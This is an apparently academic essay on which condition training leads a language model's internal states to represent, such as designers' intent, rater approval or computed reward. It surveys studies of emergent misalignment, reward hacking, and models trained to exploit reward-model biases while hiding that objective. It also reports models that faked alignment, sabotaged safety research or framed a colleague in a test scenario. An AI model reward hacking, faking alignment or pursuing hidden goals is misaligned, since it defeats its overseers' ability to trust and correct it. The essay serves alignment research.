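In the toy case at $t = 0.4$, the error is about 1.62 in the examples where intent and approval disagree and 0.09 in the others. If the intent feature could change, training would push it by far the hardest to switch sign in the examples where they disagree. A state could therefore gain control because it tracked intent and then come to track approval. An experimenter who found the state's direction before training and looked for the same direction afterwards might wrongly conclude that the concept of intent had control.

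Training can also build new features instead of recruiting existing ones. Research on models trained to reason gives some support to both possibilities. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) argues that this training reuses representations the base model already had. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) cites analyses in which fine-tuning created new directions in activation space for features related to reasoning. *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) concludes that such training reorganises how a model's internal states develop as it reasons.

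The size of the head start also depends on the training method. Many developers use Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales the updates. On its first step, Adam moves every weight by about the same amount, however large or small the gradient. A feature with three times the activation then gains influence three times as fast at first, rather than nine times as it would under plain gradient descent.

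To show that training recruited an existing concept, researchers have to find the concept before training, then show that its influence on behaviour grew because of what the concept tracked. None of the experiments below does all of this for a concept of designers' intent, but several do part of it for other concepts.

### Insecure code and the toxic persona

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python coding tasks with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for the flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. Afterwards the model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. As a control, they trained on similar insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, and they didn't find the broad misbehaviour, so the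 flawed code alone can't explain it.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They also produced it by training GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, while models trained on good advice stayed aligned. To find out what had changed inside the models, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activation patterns down into many separate features. They trained it on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data because they expected the important concepts to form during pretraining.

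Wang and colleagues selected 1,000 of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features whose activation had increased after fine-tuning, and steered the model with each of them. Ten had especially strong control over misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers. The increase in this feature's activation alone separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one.

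Their explanation is close to the gradient account above. A model learns many personas in pretraining, including bad ones. Strengthening a bad persona makes bad code or bad advice more likely, which lowers the loss, but the persona is also associated with many other behaviours. They found the same broad effect when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini for incorrect answers. Since a reward is just one number, they suggest that training was probably using a representation the model already had.

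The steering experiments show that the persona feature can produce misalignment, but not that fine-tuning had to work through it. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this more directly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same responses through the model twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as carefully cautious. Because the responses were identical, the differences in activations reflected the description of the speaker. Nadaf used these differences to pick out a small set of directions in activation space, and saved the set before doing any fine-tuning.

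Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice in a narrow domain while removing these directions from its activations throughout training. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0.0%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to a model that had not been trained on the bad advice raised misalignment to 45.4%, but adding a random direction of the same size had no effect.

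This roughly tests the gradient account. How much training changes a weight depends on the activation of the feature it reads, so if an experimenter removes the activation, the weight doesn't change. It is also the best evidence here that training gave an existing state more control. But the model also failed to learn the narrow task, and its score for giving the kind of bad advice it was trained on fell from 0.902 to zero. Nadaf points out that the directions may partly represent being a reckless adviser on one subject, in which case removing them would have stopped the model from learning any bad character. The directions also came from a model that had already been through post-training, so they may not date from pretraining.

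Nadaf also found a small difference between the first update on insecure code and the first update on the same code with an educational framing. Both pushed the model towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. The insecure code pushed harder, but the difference was only about 7% of the push the two had in common, and a first update on harmless chat pushed harder than either. After 375 updates, the educational models gave at least as many misaligned answers as the insecure ones.

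Nadaf also describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering a smaller model *away* from the persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. They suggest that training compensated for the subtraction. In terms of the formula, the subtraction increased an error that strengthening the persona could correct. They ran each version only once, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

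### Follow-ups and failed replications

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reproduced Betley's result in GPT-4o but found a consistent effect in only two of 12 openly available models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. Betley and colleagues had themselves found that 20% of responses were misaligned on eight questions they had selected, compared with 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

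Schreiber and Goldstein also saved copies of the models during training. On average, models had learned 93% of the skill of writing insecure code before misalignment appeared. This counts against the idea that a model learns the task by adopting a bad persona, and suggests that the narrow skill comes first and the persona gains influence as training continues. However, Wang and colleagues saw the toxic persona feature become more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while their tests for misalignment still gave a score of zero. A persona could therefore gain some influence well before it shows in a model's answers.

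Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how aligned its answers to them would be afterwards. This also suggests that fine-tuning builds on existing structure, though it doesn't show what that structure represents.

The measurements are also open to doubt. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that measured rates depend on a small set of questions, the choice of judge and the threshold for counting an answer as misaligned. They found that models with similar overall rates can behave very differently. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect highly sensitive to apparently minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a few good examples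 seemed to repair a misaligned model almost at once.

Wang and colleagues had also reported that 35 training steps on secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1%. *An Emergent Mirage* doesn't show that response length explains this result, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) give another reason to treat it cautiously in *Conditional misalignment*. They trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation. The models could appear aligned on the usual questions and still be misaligned when the prompt contained cues related to code.

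They found the same pattern when they mixed good and bad examples. When 90% of the training data was insecure code and the rest was good conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary questions. When a prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the figure was 25.0%. In another experiment, they trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes were poisonous. One of these models gave no misaligned answers when the user said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip.

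A person's desires are also active only in some situations, but a desire to harm people should respond to opportunities for harm, and formatting an answer as a string doesn't create such an opportunity. The studies of emergent misalignment therefore provide fairly good evidence that an existing concept can gain control of behaviour, but little evidence of a desire to harm people. A disposition to continue in the voice of a bad character would explain most of the results.

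### Learning to serve a reward model

Another experiment comes closer to giving a model a goal. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, which score responses during reinforcement learning, and to hide that it was doing so. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B and described each stage in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

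Sheshadri and colleagues first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as giving high scores to responses that recommend films, encourage people to vote or write numbers with unnecessary decimal places. They then post-trained the model on pairs of responses in which the preferred response exploited more of the biases that applied to the prompt. They held out five biases at this stage, removing every example where one of the five applied or where a response exploited one.

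The training made the model exploit the held-out biases more often, even though it had only been given descriptions of them and never rewarded for exploiting them. Separate habits, each strengthened by its own examples, wouldn't explain this. Something the biases had in common must have gained influence over the model's responses.

Sheshadri and colleagues got this result with direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the better response in each pair relative to the worse one. Supervised fine-tuning on the high-scoring responses alone generalised less well. On the gradient account, this may be because comparing two responses cancels much of the gradient from what they share, so more of the update goes to the features that distinguish them. The replication doesn't test this explanation.

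The experimenters found a feature inside the model that was active both when the model exploited several different reward-model biases and when it read the documents about them. They used an autoencoder that hadn't been trained on those documents, so the feature didn't come from training the autoencoder on them. But in the original Llama, the feature responded mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry. It seems to have become associated with reward-model biases during training on the documents. If so, post-training recruited a concept that the experimenters had only recently taught the model, rather than one from ordinary pretraining. They also didn't report steering the model with the feature, so it may have accompanied the behaviour without causing it.

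This is better evidence of a desire than emergent misalignment is, because the model combined information from the documents with an inclination from post-training and produced new behaviour that fitted both. The shopper would use a new item on his list in the same way. However, the documents may simply have taught the model what a certain kind of AI does, and post-training may have made it more inclined to act like that AI. It would then exploit a held-out bias because doing so was part of the role, without aiming at a high score.

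One could test whether a model wants high scores or is playing a role by telling it that reward models no longer have a certain bias. A model that wanted high scores should stop exploiting the bias, while one playing a role might continue. Asking the model about its goal hasn't settled the question. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that trains models to report behaviours they have learned. On the Llama replication, it revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, but the model never reported that it was optimising for a reward model's scores.

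### Permission to cheat

An Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues, 2025), found that the meaning of an action during training can affect what a model learns from it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks where cheating could earn the reward. The models learned to cheat, and some then pretended to be aligned, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting, the models still learned to cheat but didn't develop this broader misbehaviour.

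The gradient account suggests an explanation. If a model cheats when it isn't supposed to, features related to breaking rules or deceiving people may be active, and a high reward then strengthens their influence along with the cheating. If the prompt permits cheating, those features are less active, so the reward strengthens their influence less.

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that a model could pass only by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. They trained five models in each condition. The models that learned to cheat without permission became more misaligned on three kinds of evaluation, including a scenario in which an AI trading assistant could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that had permission to cheat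 scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat.

Golechha, Black and Bloom at AISI had more mixed results. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, they report that models from two openly available families consistently learned to cheat but only sometimes became misaligned. The effect of permission was unclear, and in one set of runs, models given inoculation prompts had the highest rates of misalignment on two evaluations. The researchers suggest that the models may have memorised the three tricks available to them without forming a general tendency to exploit scoring.

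*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole at rates near 100% when the training prompt included a sentence pointing towards it, but almost never after the experimenters removed that sentence. The paper describes the cheating as conditional on the prompt and not deeply internalised.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that prompts that are better at producing the unwanted behaviour before training tend to be better at stopping the model from learning it. This makes sense in supervised fine-tuning, because if the prompt already makes the model give the bad response, little error remains and training changes the weights less.

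The models may still learn something quite shallow from permission. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculation prompts can later trigger misalignment, as can harmless prompts with a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. In these cases the models seem to have learned something about the prompt's style rather than that cheating is acceptable when people allow it.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. Afterwards the model spoke favourably of reward hacking, defended this opinion when challenged and became more approving of its own cheating. Yet when it learned to cheat through reinforcement learning, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents. Misalignment scores ranged from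 0.37 to 0.55 across runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 across runs without them.

In a further test, Jose and Stastny used documents to connect reward hacking with particular ethical positions. Models that then learned to cheat also adopted those positions, although the reward had nothing to do with ethics. They conclude that documents can add a new association but do not easily override an existing one, such as the association between cheating and being bad.

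This test is good evidence for part of the recruitment story, because it shows that rewarding one behaviour can give influence to whatever the model already associates with it. But the ethical positions didn't help the model get the reward. They gained influence through their association with a behaviour that did, so we can't say that training selected them for what they indicated. As for desire, framing a colleague to expand one's own role is a means to an end, but the scenario presented the means and the end to the model together. To show whether the end guided the model's choice, a test would have to change what the model believed about the consequences.

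### Teaching the concept before post-training

If existing associations have so much effect, developers might do better to shape them from the start. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained one on ordinary data and another on data with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on ordinary data plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

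Tice and colleagues then gave each model a situation and asked it to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action. The model trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. The rate was 31% with the filtered data, 51% with the documents about bad behaviour and 9% with the documents about good behaviour. They had written thousands of documents for each of these questions, so they also tested a separate set for which they had written none. The documents about good behaviour reduced the rate on that set from 40% to 6%, while the documents about bad behaviour made no difference.

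All four models then went through the same post-training. When a prompt asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the good documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. The effect of the bad documents didn't last in the same way, since after post-training the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary data.

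This experiment shows that pretraining can change a model's inclinations and later training doesn't necessarily erase the change. It doesn't test recruitment, because Tice and colleagues didn't look for an internal concept or trace its influence. A choice between two written options also shows at most a disposition. The model may only have been predicting what the AI in such a description would do.

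In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment much closer to the toy case. Midtraining here means further training on documents between pretraining and post-training. In the task they invented, a model chooses ships for trading runs. They trained one version of the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a Charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then trained both versions on 8,192 examples in which following the Charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.

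When Baines and colleagues tested the models on cases where the Charter and profit conflicted, the first version followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time. The final training examples were consistent with both motives, so the documents must have caused the difference. This is fairly strong evidence that ambiguous training can put a concept the model already has in control of its behaviour.

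They then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the two motives conflicted and the right answer followed the motive opposite to the one in the documents. The first version now followed the Charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit only 46% of the time. As in the toy case, a few systematic exceptions affected the outcome more than the many examples that fitted both motives. However, the models were much more complicated than that two-weight example, and the experiment didn't measure how control changed during training.

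The Charter model that had seen the exceptions kept endorsing the Charter in conversation about as much as the model that hadn't. An experimenter who only asked the models about their motives would have seen no difference between them.

Baines and colleagues also tested how far the Charter had become a general standard. They fine-tuned models on examples of five of its seven rules, then tested them on the other two, which the models had only read about. The Charter documents raised compliance with those two rules from 19% to 53% in one large model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. A model that wanted to follow the Charter and knew its rules should have followed them much more reliably. After training that included the 2% of exceptions, the Charter model was also less likely to follow the Charter as doing so became more expensive. People also act against their desires when fulfilling them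 is too expensive, so this doesn't rule out a desire, but it does show that a few examples had given profit a strong influence on the model's choices.

Reinforcement learning weakened the effect of the documents further. In another model, the documents about the Charter raised the rate at which it followed the Charter by 34 points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the model reasoned in writing, it often used the Charter to narrow the options, sometimes quoting phrases it could have learned only from the documents, and then picked the most profitable ship anyway. The Charter still helped to shape the model's reasoning, but it didn't determine what the model did.

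## Which condition the state was recruited to indicate

Baines and colleagues trained their models on choices that fitted both the Charter and the pursuit of profit. Much ordinary post-training is ambiguous in the same way. When a language model does what its designers intend, its response usually also fits their written instructions, pleases the people who rate it and earns a high reward. A state that gained control of the model's behavior during such training was correlated with all of these conditions. On Dretske's theory, the state represents the condition that learning recruited it to indicate, so the theory has to determine which condition that was.

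### A rat, a dog and some butterflies

Stich (1990), in *Building Belief*, put this problem to Dretske with a more detailed version of the example in which a rat presses a lever for food when a light is on. The experimenter closes a switch that turns on the light and closes a second switch, which connects the lever to the food dispenser. The obvious answer is that $C$, the state that learning recruited in the rat's brain, represents the light. But $C$ also indicates that each switch is closed, that the city's power grid is working and that pressing the lever will bring food. Stich is happy to exclude the power grid, but he has no idea how to choose among the other candidates, because Dretske never analysed the notion of function and Stich's own intuitions don't give an answer.

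Because the food depended on the light, Lockery and Stich can explain why learning recruited $C$ and not a state that tracked noises in the corridor. But this explanation doesn't settle whether $C$ is about the light or the second switch, because $C$ correlated with both and learning would have recruited it either way.

In Stich's next, less artificial case, Fido's owner, Clyde, sometimes comes home drunk and beats him. When Clyde is drunk he fumbles with the lock, and Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the sound. Fido's internal state indicates the sound, the fumbling, Clyde's drunkenness, Clyde's bad mood, and that Fido will get a beating unless he hides. Suppose Clyde comes home sober one evening with his arm in plaster and fumbles with the lock. Fido's state is correct if it represents fumbling, but mistaken if it represents a drunken Clyde.

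The third case concerns monarch butterflies, which taste foul, so birds that eat one soon learn to avoid them. Viceroys look like monarchs but don't taste foul. If a bird lives where there are no viceroys, the state that makes it avoid butterflies indicates that a monarch is present. If it lives among both species and can't tell them apart, the state indicates only that a monarch or a viceroy is present. Stich then imagines a region with no viceroys at one end and more and more of them towards the other. There is no particular density of viceroys at which the bird's state stops indicating monarchs alone. So when a bird in the middle avoids a rare viceroy, it is unclear whether the bird has mistaken it for a monarch or correctly recognised a monarch-or-viceroy.

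### Intent and its rivals

A rival condition is anything other than the designers' intent that correlated with it in training. Suppose the designers train a network to summarise medical studies for doctors, and they want accurate summaries that mention every serious side effect. The table lists four rival conditions, each with a case where it differs from what the designers intend.

| Rival condition | Why it usually goes with intent | Case that separates them | What a network that followed the rival would do |
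|---|---|---|---|
| Written specification | The designers wrote it to describe what they want | The guidelines say to list the side effects in the abstract, but a serious one appears only in the results | Leave out the serious side effect |
| Rater approval | Raters usually like accurate summaries | The findings are uncertain, but the raters prefer a confident tone | Overstate the findings |
| Computed reward | The scoring program gives points for mentioning side effects | The program doesn't check whether the side effects are real | Invent side effects |
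| What a helpful assistant character would do | Helpful people usually try to do what others want | The designers want no medical advice, but such a character would suggest a dose | Suggest a dose |

The rival conditions can also differ from one another, for instance when a reward model poorly predicts what raters would like. Computed reward is a realistic candidate, since the hidden-objectives study trained a model to exploit reward-model biases it had encountered only in written descriptions.

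An example in *Making AI Intelligible* (Cappelen and Dever 2021) raises the same question about approval. A bank refuses Lucie a mortgage because a neural network called SmartCredit gives her a score of 550. She asks what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank explains that programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, adjusting it until its outputs came close to the scores human assessors had given. With other training data, the same network could have learned to predict people's favourite films.

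This history explains why the number has something to do with credit, but not why 550 means that Lucie is a poor risk rather than that a human assessor would have given her about 550. Training compared each output with an assessor's score, never with whether the person repaid a loan. A similar problem arises for a network that learns from raters, because training compares its responses with what the raters liked.

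### An unknown fact or no fact

If training included none of the cases in the table, the network's state may represent one of the conditions without anyone having found out which, or there may be no fact about which condition it represents.

The network's weights determine how it would respond to a study whose worst side effect appears only in the results, even if nothing like it appeared in training. Baines and colleagues' two models were given the same ambiguous examples, but they behaved in opposite ways when the Charter and profit conflicted.

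Facts about behaviour may not settle content, though. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, describes a dispute over whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only track what people do. He observes that psychologists in such disputes often disagree about more than what the infants respond to and how they are disposed to behave. They also lack a theory of what those facts imply about content.

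Dretske's theory makes content depend on the history of learning. If intent and approval always coincided in post-training, nothing in that history favoured one over the other, and the network's later behaviour can't change this. So, as far as post-training goes, his theory implies that there is no fact about which of them the state represents.

Pretraining could have recruited separate states for intention and approval, since novels are full of people who flatter their employer while ignoring what he wants. But a function can be lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight, although its ancestors' forelimbs did. Some philosophers therefore tie functions to recent selection, and on that view post-training could replace the content that pretraining had given the state.

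Other philosophers accept that content can be indeterminate. Jerry Fodor imagined a frog in a place where all flies, and nothing else, are small, dark and moving. Its visual state could be about flies or about small, dark, moving things. Dennett thinks such indeterminacy is harmless. Bergman (2021) compares it to vagueness and argues that there are good reasons to think it doesn't extend to human beliefs and desires.

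The view that there is no fact about which condition a state represents is easy to accept for Fodor's frog, which never meets anything that would separate the two conditions. But a widely used language model will meet such cases all the time. If there were no fact about what its state represented, it would be neither true nor false that the model had an intent-aligned goal, but the model would still either mention the side effect or leave it out.

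### When intent and reward agree 95% of the time

Real training usually includes some cases that separate intent from its rivals, if only by accident. Suppose developers consider 1,000 possible responses, of which they intend half and the scoring program rewards half:

| | Rewarded | Not rewarded |
|---|---|---|
| Intended | 475 | 25 |
| Not intended | 25 | 475 |

Intent and reward agree in 950 cases, or 95%. If a state $C$ occurs with exactly the 500 intended responses, then

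$$P(\text{intended} \mid C) = 1, \qquad P(\text{rewarded} \mid C) = \frac{475}{500} = 0.95.$$

By Dretske's strict definition, $C$ indicates intent and not reward if it occurs with exactly the intended responses, and the reverse if it occurs with exactly the rewarded ones. The definition gives this clear an answer only if $C$ matches one of the two conditions perfectly. If $C$ occurs even once with a response that is neither intended nor rewarded, it indicates neither condition. If $C$ occurs exactly when a response is intended or rewarded or both, it indicates only that at least one of the two is the case. A state with this content would be correct when it occurred with a summary that had earned a point for invented side effects.

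Dretske answered Stich by insisting that indication requires certainty. On this view, the bird's state indicates monarchs only where there are no viceroys, so a single stray viceroy would change what it indicates. He did allow indication to depend on local conditions. In his own neighbourhood, a ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, even if animals press the buttons elsewhere. A defender could similarly treat the 50 cases where intent and reward disagree as outside normal conditions. But then $C$ would indicate both intent and reward, and the original problem would remain. The defender could instead exclude only some of the 50, but nothing in the definition determines which ones.

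A network's features are rarely perfect, so we need a graded notion. One simple measure is how much the presence of $C$ raises the probability of a condition $F$:

$$\Delta_F = P(F \mid C) - P(F \mid \text{not } C).$$

Suppose $C$ occurs with 450 of the responses that are both intended and rewarded, 15 that are only intended, 5 that are only rewarded and 10 that are neither. It then occurs 480 times in all, and

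$$\Delta_{\text{intent}} = \frac{465}{480} - \frac{35}{520} \approx 0.90, \qquad \Delta_{\text{reward}} = \frac{455}{480} - \frac{45}{520} \approx 0.86.$$

On the strict definition, $C$ indicates neither condition. On the graded one it indicates both, and intent slightly better.

But we can't just pick the condition with the highest score. Stich's bird can't tell the butterflies apart, so wherever there are viceroys, its state is a better sign of a monarch-or-viceroy than of a monarch. Correlation also can't tell us when a state misrepresents something. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes someone wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image entering their eyes, who reaches left for an object on the right. Their visual system seems to have misrepresented where the object is, but its states carry as much information about the object's location as anyone else's.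 Likewise, a state that was active exactly when the designers did *not* want something would carry full information about what they wanted.

A graded notion of indication becomes more useful when we combine it with the history of learning. The bird learned to avoid these butterflies because some tasted foul, and all the foul ones were monarchs. So we can say that learning recruited the bird's internal state because the state raised the probability that a monarch was present, and that the bird makes a mistake whenever it avoids a viceroy. Dretske can't give this answer if he requires certainty, because the state never strictly indicated monarchs where viceroys also lived.

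Reward has the same role in a network's training as the foul taste, which counts against the hypothesis about intent. Training reinforced the 25 responses that were rewarded but not intended, and it didn't reinforce the 25 that were intended but not rewarded. By this reasoning, $C$ gained control because it was a sign of reward, even though it was a slightly better sign of intent. In the toy calculation, too, intent lost control when another feature predicted how the labels departed from intent.

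This reasoning may prove too much. Every state that gains control of behavior through reinforcement does so because of reward. If that made reward the state's content, the rat's state could only be about food, and no state learned this way could be about a light. A theory of content therefore needs some way for such states to be about something other than the reward.

### What each theory would assign to the network

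Dretske proposed in 1986, in response to a similar problem, that a creature must be able to learn new ways of detecting what it represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the example of some ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which pull them down towards oxygen-free mud. It is unclear whether the magnets have the function of indicating the mud or only the direction of the magnetic field. If a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the more distant condition, there is no fixed list of nearer signs for its state to be about.

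A language model may be able to learn an almost unlimited number of new signs of what its designers want, from a phrase in a prompt to a complaint about last week's summaries. That would favour intent over the written specification, which is only one such sign. It wouldn't favour intent over rater approval, because there are just as many signs of what raters like. Philosophers also dispute whether the proposal solves the original problem. Under Dretske's strict definition of indication, his theory assigns an imperfect state none of the conditions in the table.

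In Millikan's theory, a representation's content depends on the mechanism that uses it, which she calls its consumer. A frog's visual signals go to a mechanism that shoots out its tongue. Evolution preserved this mechanism because it caught food when the signals corresponded to food. The signals are therefore about food, even if many of them were false alarms. They aren't about oxygen, although the frog needs it, because oxygen is present whether or not there is a signal. By the same reasoning, a network's state isn't about whether the scoring program is running.

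In a network, Millikan's consumers would be the later computations that turn $C$ into a response. Training kept them because their responses scored well. If the scores came from raters, then $C$ had to correspond to what raters liked, and its correspondence to intent helped only when the raters agreed with the designers. On Millikan's theory, $C$ would therefore represent rater approval if training included cases where raters and designers disagreed. If there were no such cases, the theory would leave open whether $C$ represents rater approval or the designers' intent.

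A story by Pietroski, retold in the encyclopedia, makes this result less worrying than it sounds. The kimu are imaginary creatures that enjoy seeing red, so they climb a hill every morning to look at the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, the state that red things produce in the kimu means that there are no snorf nearby. But if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would join them. Similarly, a network could have a state that represented approval on Millikan's theory, because approval had kept it in place. The network could still follow signs of what the designers intended when the raters would have liked something else.

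In Karen Neander's theory, a state's content is what the system has the function of responding to. A frog's eyes are sensitive to small, dark, moving things, but not to whether those things are nutritious. Evolution can't have favoured a sensitivity that frogs never had, so the frog's state is about small, dark, moving things. Applied to a network, the theory rules out computed reward and the raters' verdict as the content, because both come after the network has responded and so can't have caused the state that led to the response. The designers' intention comes earlier, and may have caused the words in the prompt.

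The written specification is still a candidate for what the state is about, because the words are a nearer cause of the state than the intention behind them. Under Neander's rule, a state is about the more distant cause if selection favoured responding to the nearer one as a means of responding to the distant one. A network's state would then be about intent if training favoured attention to the words as a way of reaching the intention behind them. This is plausible only if a literal reading sometimes scored worse. However, Neander meant her theory for perception, and a concept of intent is very different from a perceptual state. The intention behind a prompt is also often a user's rather than a designer's.

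On Shea's theory, a system has representations if it produces certain outcomes in a range of circumstances, if something such as learning has stabilised those outcomes, and if its internal states have relations to the world that it can exploit. A state's content depends on which of these relations explains how the system achieves the outcome. If the outcome is a high score, the state's correlation with whatever the scorer rewards explains it. If the outcome is that doctors get the summaries the designers wanted, the state's correlation with intent explains it. Training stabilised the high score more directly, so on Shea's theory the state probably represents whatever the scorer rewards. But Shea also allows functions to come from design, in which case the state could represent intent. He sets beliefs and desires aside as harder cases, so applying his theory to a network's goals goes beyond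 what he claims for it.

Manolo Martínez's suggestion would give the most support to the view that the state was recruited to indicate the designers' intent. He thinks the frog's state is about the natural kind that explains why being small, dark, moving and nutritious so often go together. The designers' intent explains why most of the conditions in the table go together, since the designers wrote the specification, instructed the raters and commissioned the scoring program. However, an intention isn't a natural kind, and the designers didn't invent the helpful character that the network learned about from human writing.

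These theories disagree partly because they explain different things. Millikan's helps to explain why a network has the state, while Neander's comes closer to explaining what activates it. Neander's kind of explanation is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the network with new tasks, because whatever activates the state will affect what the network does.

### Letting people's purposes decide

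*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference paper, argues that the functions that give an AI's internal states their content come from people's intentions. Etiological functions, by contrast, come from a thing's history, such as natural selection or training. In the paper's terms, an AI system has a deployment function to do something if people design, deploy or use it to do that. If a company deploys a chatbot to answer factual questions, then answering them is its function, even if developers trained it to predict the next word.

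A part's deployment function is whatever it does that helps the system perform the system's own function. Suppose the medical network's function is to write the summaries its designers want, and state $C$ contributes to this by carrying information about what they want. Then carrying that information is $C$'s function, and $C$ misrepresents their wishes whenever it gets them wrong. This holds even if $C$ was a better sign of approval during training than of what the designers wanted.

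According to the paper, Hurshman (2024) objects that engineers don't know what the parts of an opaque network do, so they lack the beliefs they would need to give those parts functions. The paper replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist cracking. The Romans couldn't have known about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive in the sea, so the paper concludes that the minerals had the function of forming the structures.

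The example of the concrete gives good reason to think that a part nobody knows about can serve a purpose, but it doesn't show how to choose between two descriptions of what a part contributes. If $C$ helps the network write good summaries, it may do so by tracking what the designers want or by tracking what raters like, which is usually the same. The stated purpose gives some reason to prefer the first description, since tracking approval stops helping when the two differ. But $C$ might also help by tracking the written specification as a means of tracking intent, so Stich's problem arises again for the parts.

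A system can also have more than one purpose. Developers might design a chatbot to be honest, a shop might deploy it to sell insurance, and a criminal might use it to write fraudulent emails. Under the paper's definition, each purpose is a deployment function of the system.

The paper's main argument for deployment functions is that they fit what interpretability researchers want to explain. Researchers look inside models to predict failures and make the models more useful, so they care about the tasks people use the models for now, which may differ from what training stabilised. This argument is reasonable for successful performance, but it works less well for a state that helps a model cheat. If a state tracks flaws in a scoring program and contributes only to exploiting them, it does nothing for people's intended purpose, so it has no deployment function and, on this account, no content.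 But researchers trying to predict cheating would especially want to know what such a state represents.

The use a network is put to after training could also determine what its states represent, without changing its behaviour. Suppose two companies download identical copies of a network. One uses its copy to carry out designers' wishes, and the other to forecast what raters will like. Both copies give the same response to every prompt. Yet if the same state helps with both tasks, it could represent intent in one copy and approval in the other.

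That may be acceptable in a theory of what an artefact's parts, such as a thermostat's metal strip, are for. But the hypothesis needs much more. Suppose designers deploy Network A to carry out their wishes, though it knowingly deletes customers' records to earn points. If being deployed for that purpose gave the state that sets its standard for choosing actions the function of serving those wishes, we would have to say that the network wants to help and continually malfunctions. Saying that it wants points would be simpler and would better predict what it will do next.

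### Cases and interventions that would tell them apart

Experiments can't choose between theories of content, but they can establish the facts those theories rely on. Baker and colleagues distinguish a state that carries useful information in a usable format from a state that the system uses. A state can carry such information without affecting behaviour, as when Kwon's probes detected what a sender wanted but the model did not act on it. Researchers therefore need to find out both what activates the state and what the state then does.

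For the first task, they could write pairs of prompts that differ in only one condition. Both prompts might contain the same study and guidelines, but one would include a note from the designers saying that doctors need to know about rare side effects, and the other a note saying that doctors already know about them. If $C$ changes with the note, it is sensitive to evidence of intent. Another pair could keep the designers' note the same and change only the description of the raters' tastes. These tests bear most directly on Neander's theory, although she would also need to know what training had favoured.

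To test whether $C$ affects the summary, researchers could copy its activation pattern from one run of the network into another. If the summary changes, $C$ has some control over it, but this alone doesn't show what $C$ is about. To find out, they should copy the pattern from a run in which the designers want a cautious summary and the raters prefer a confident one. A cautious summary would then suggest that $C$ carries information about intent, and a confident one that it carries information about approval. If the designers and raters both wanted caution in the run they copied from, $C$ could be carrying information about either.

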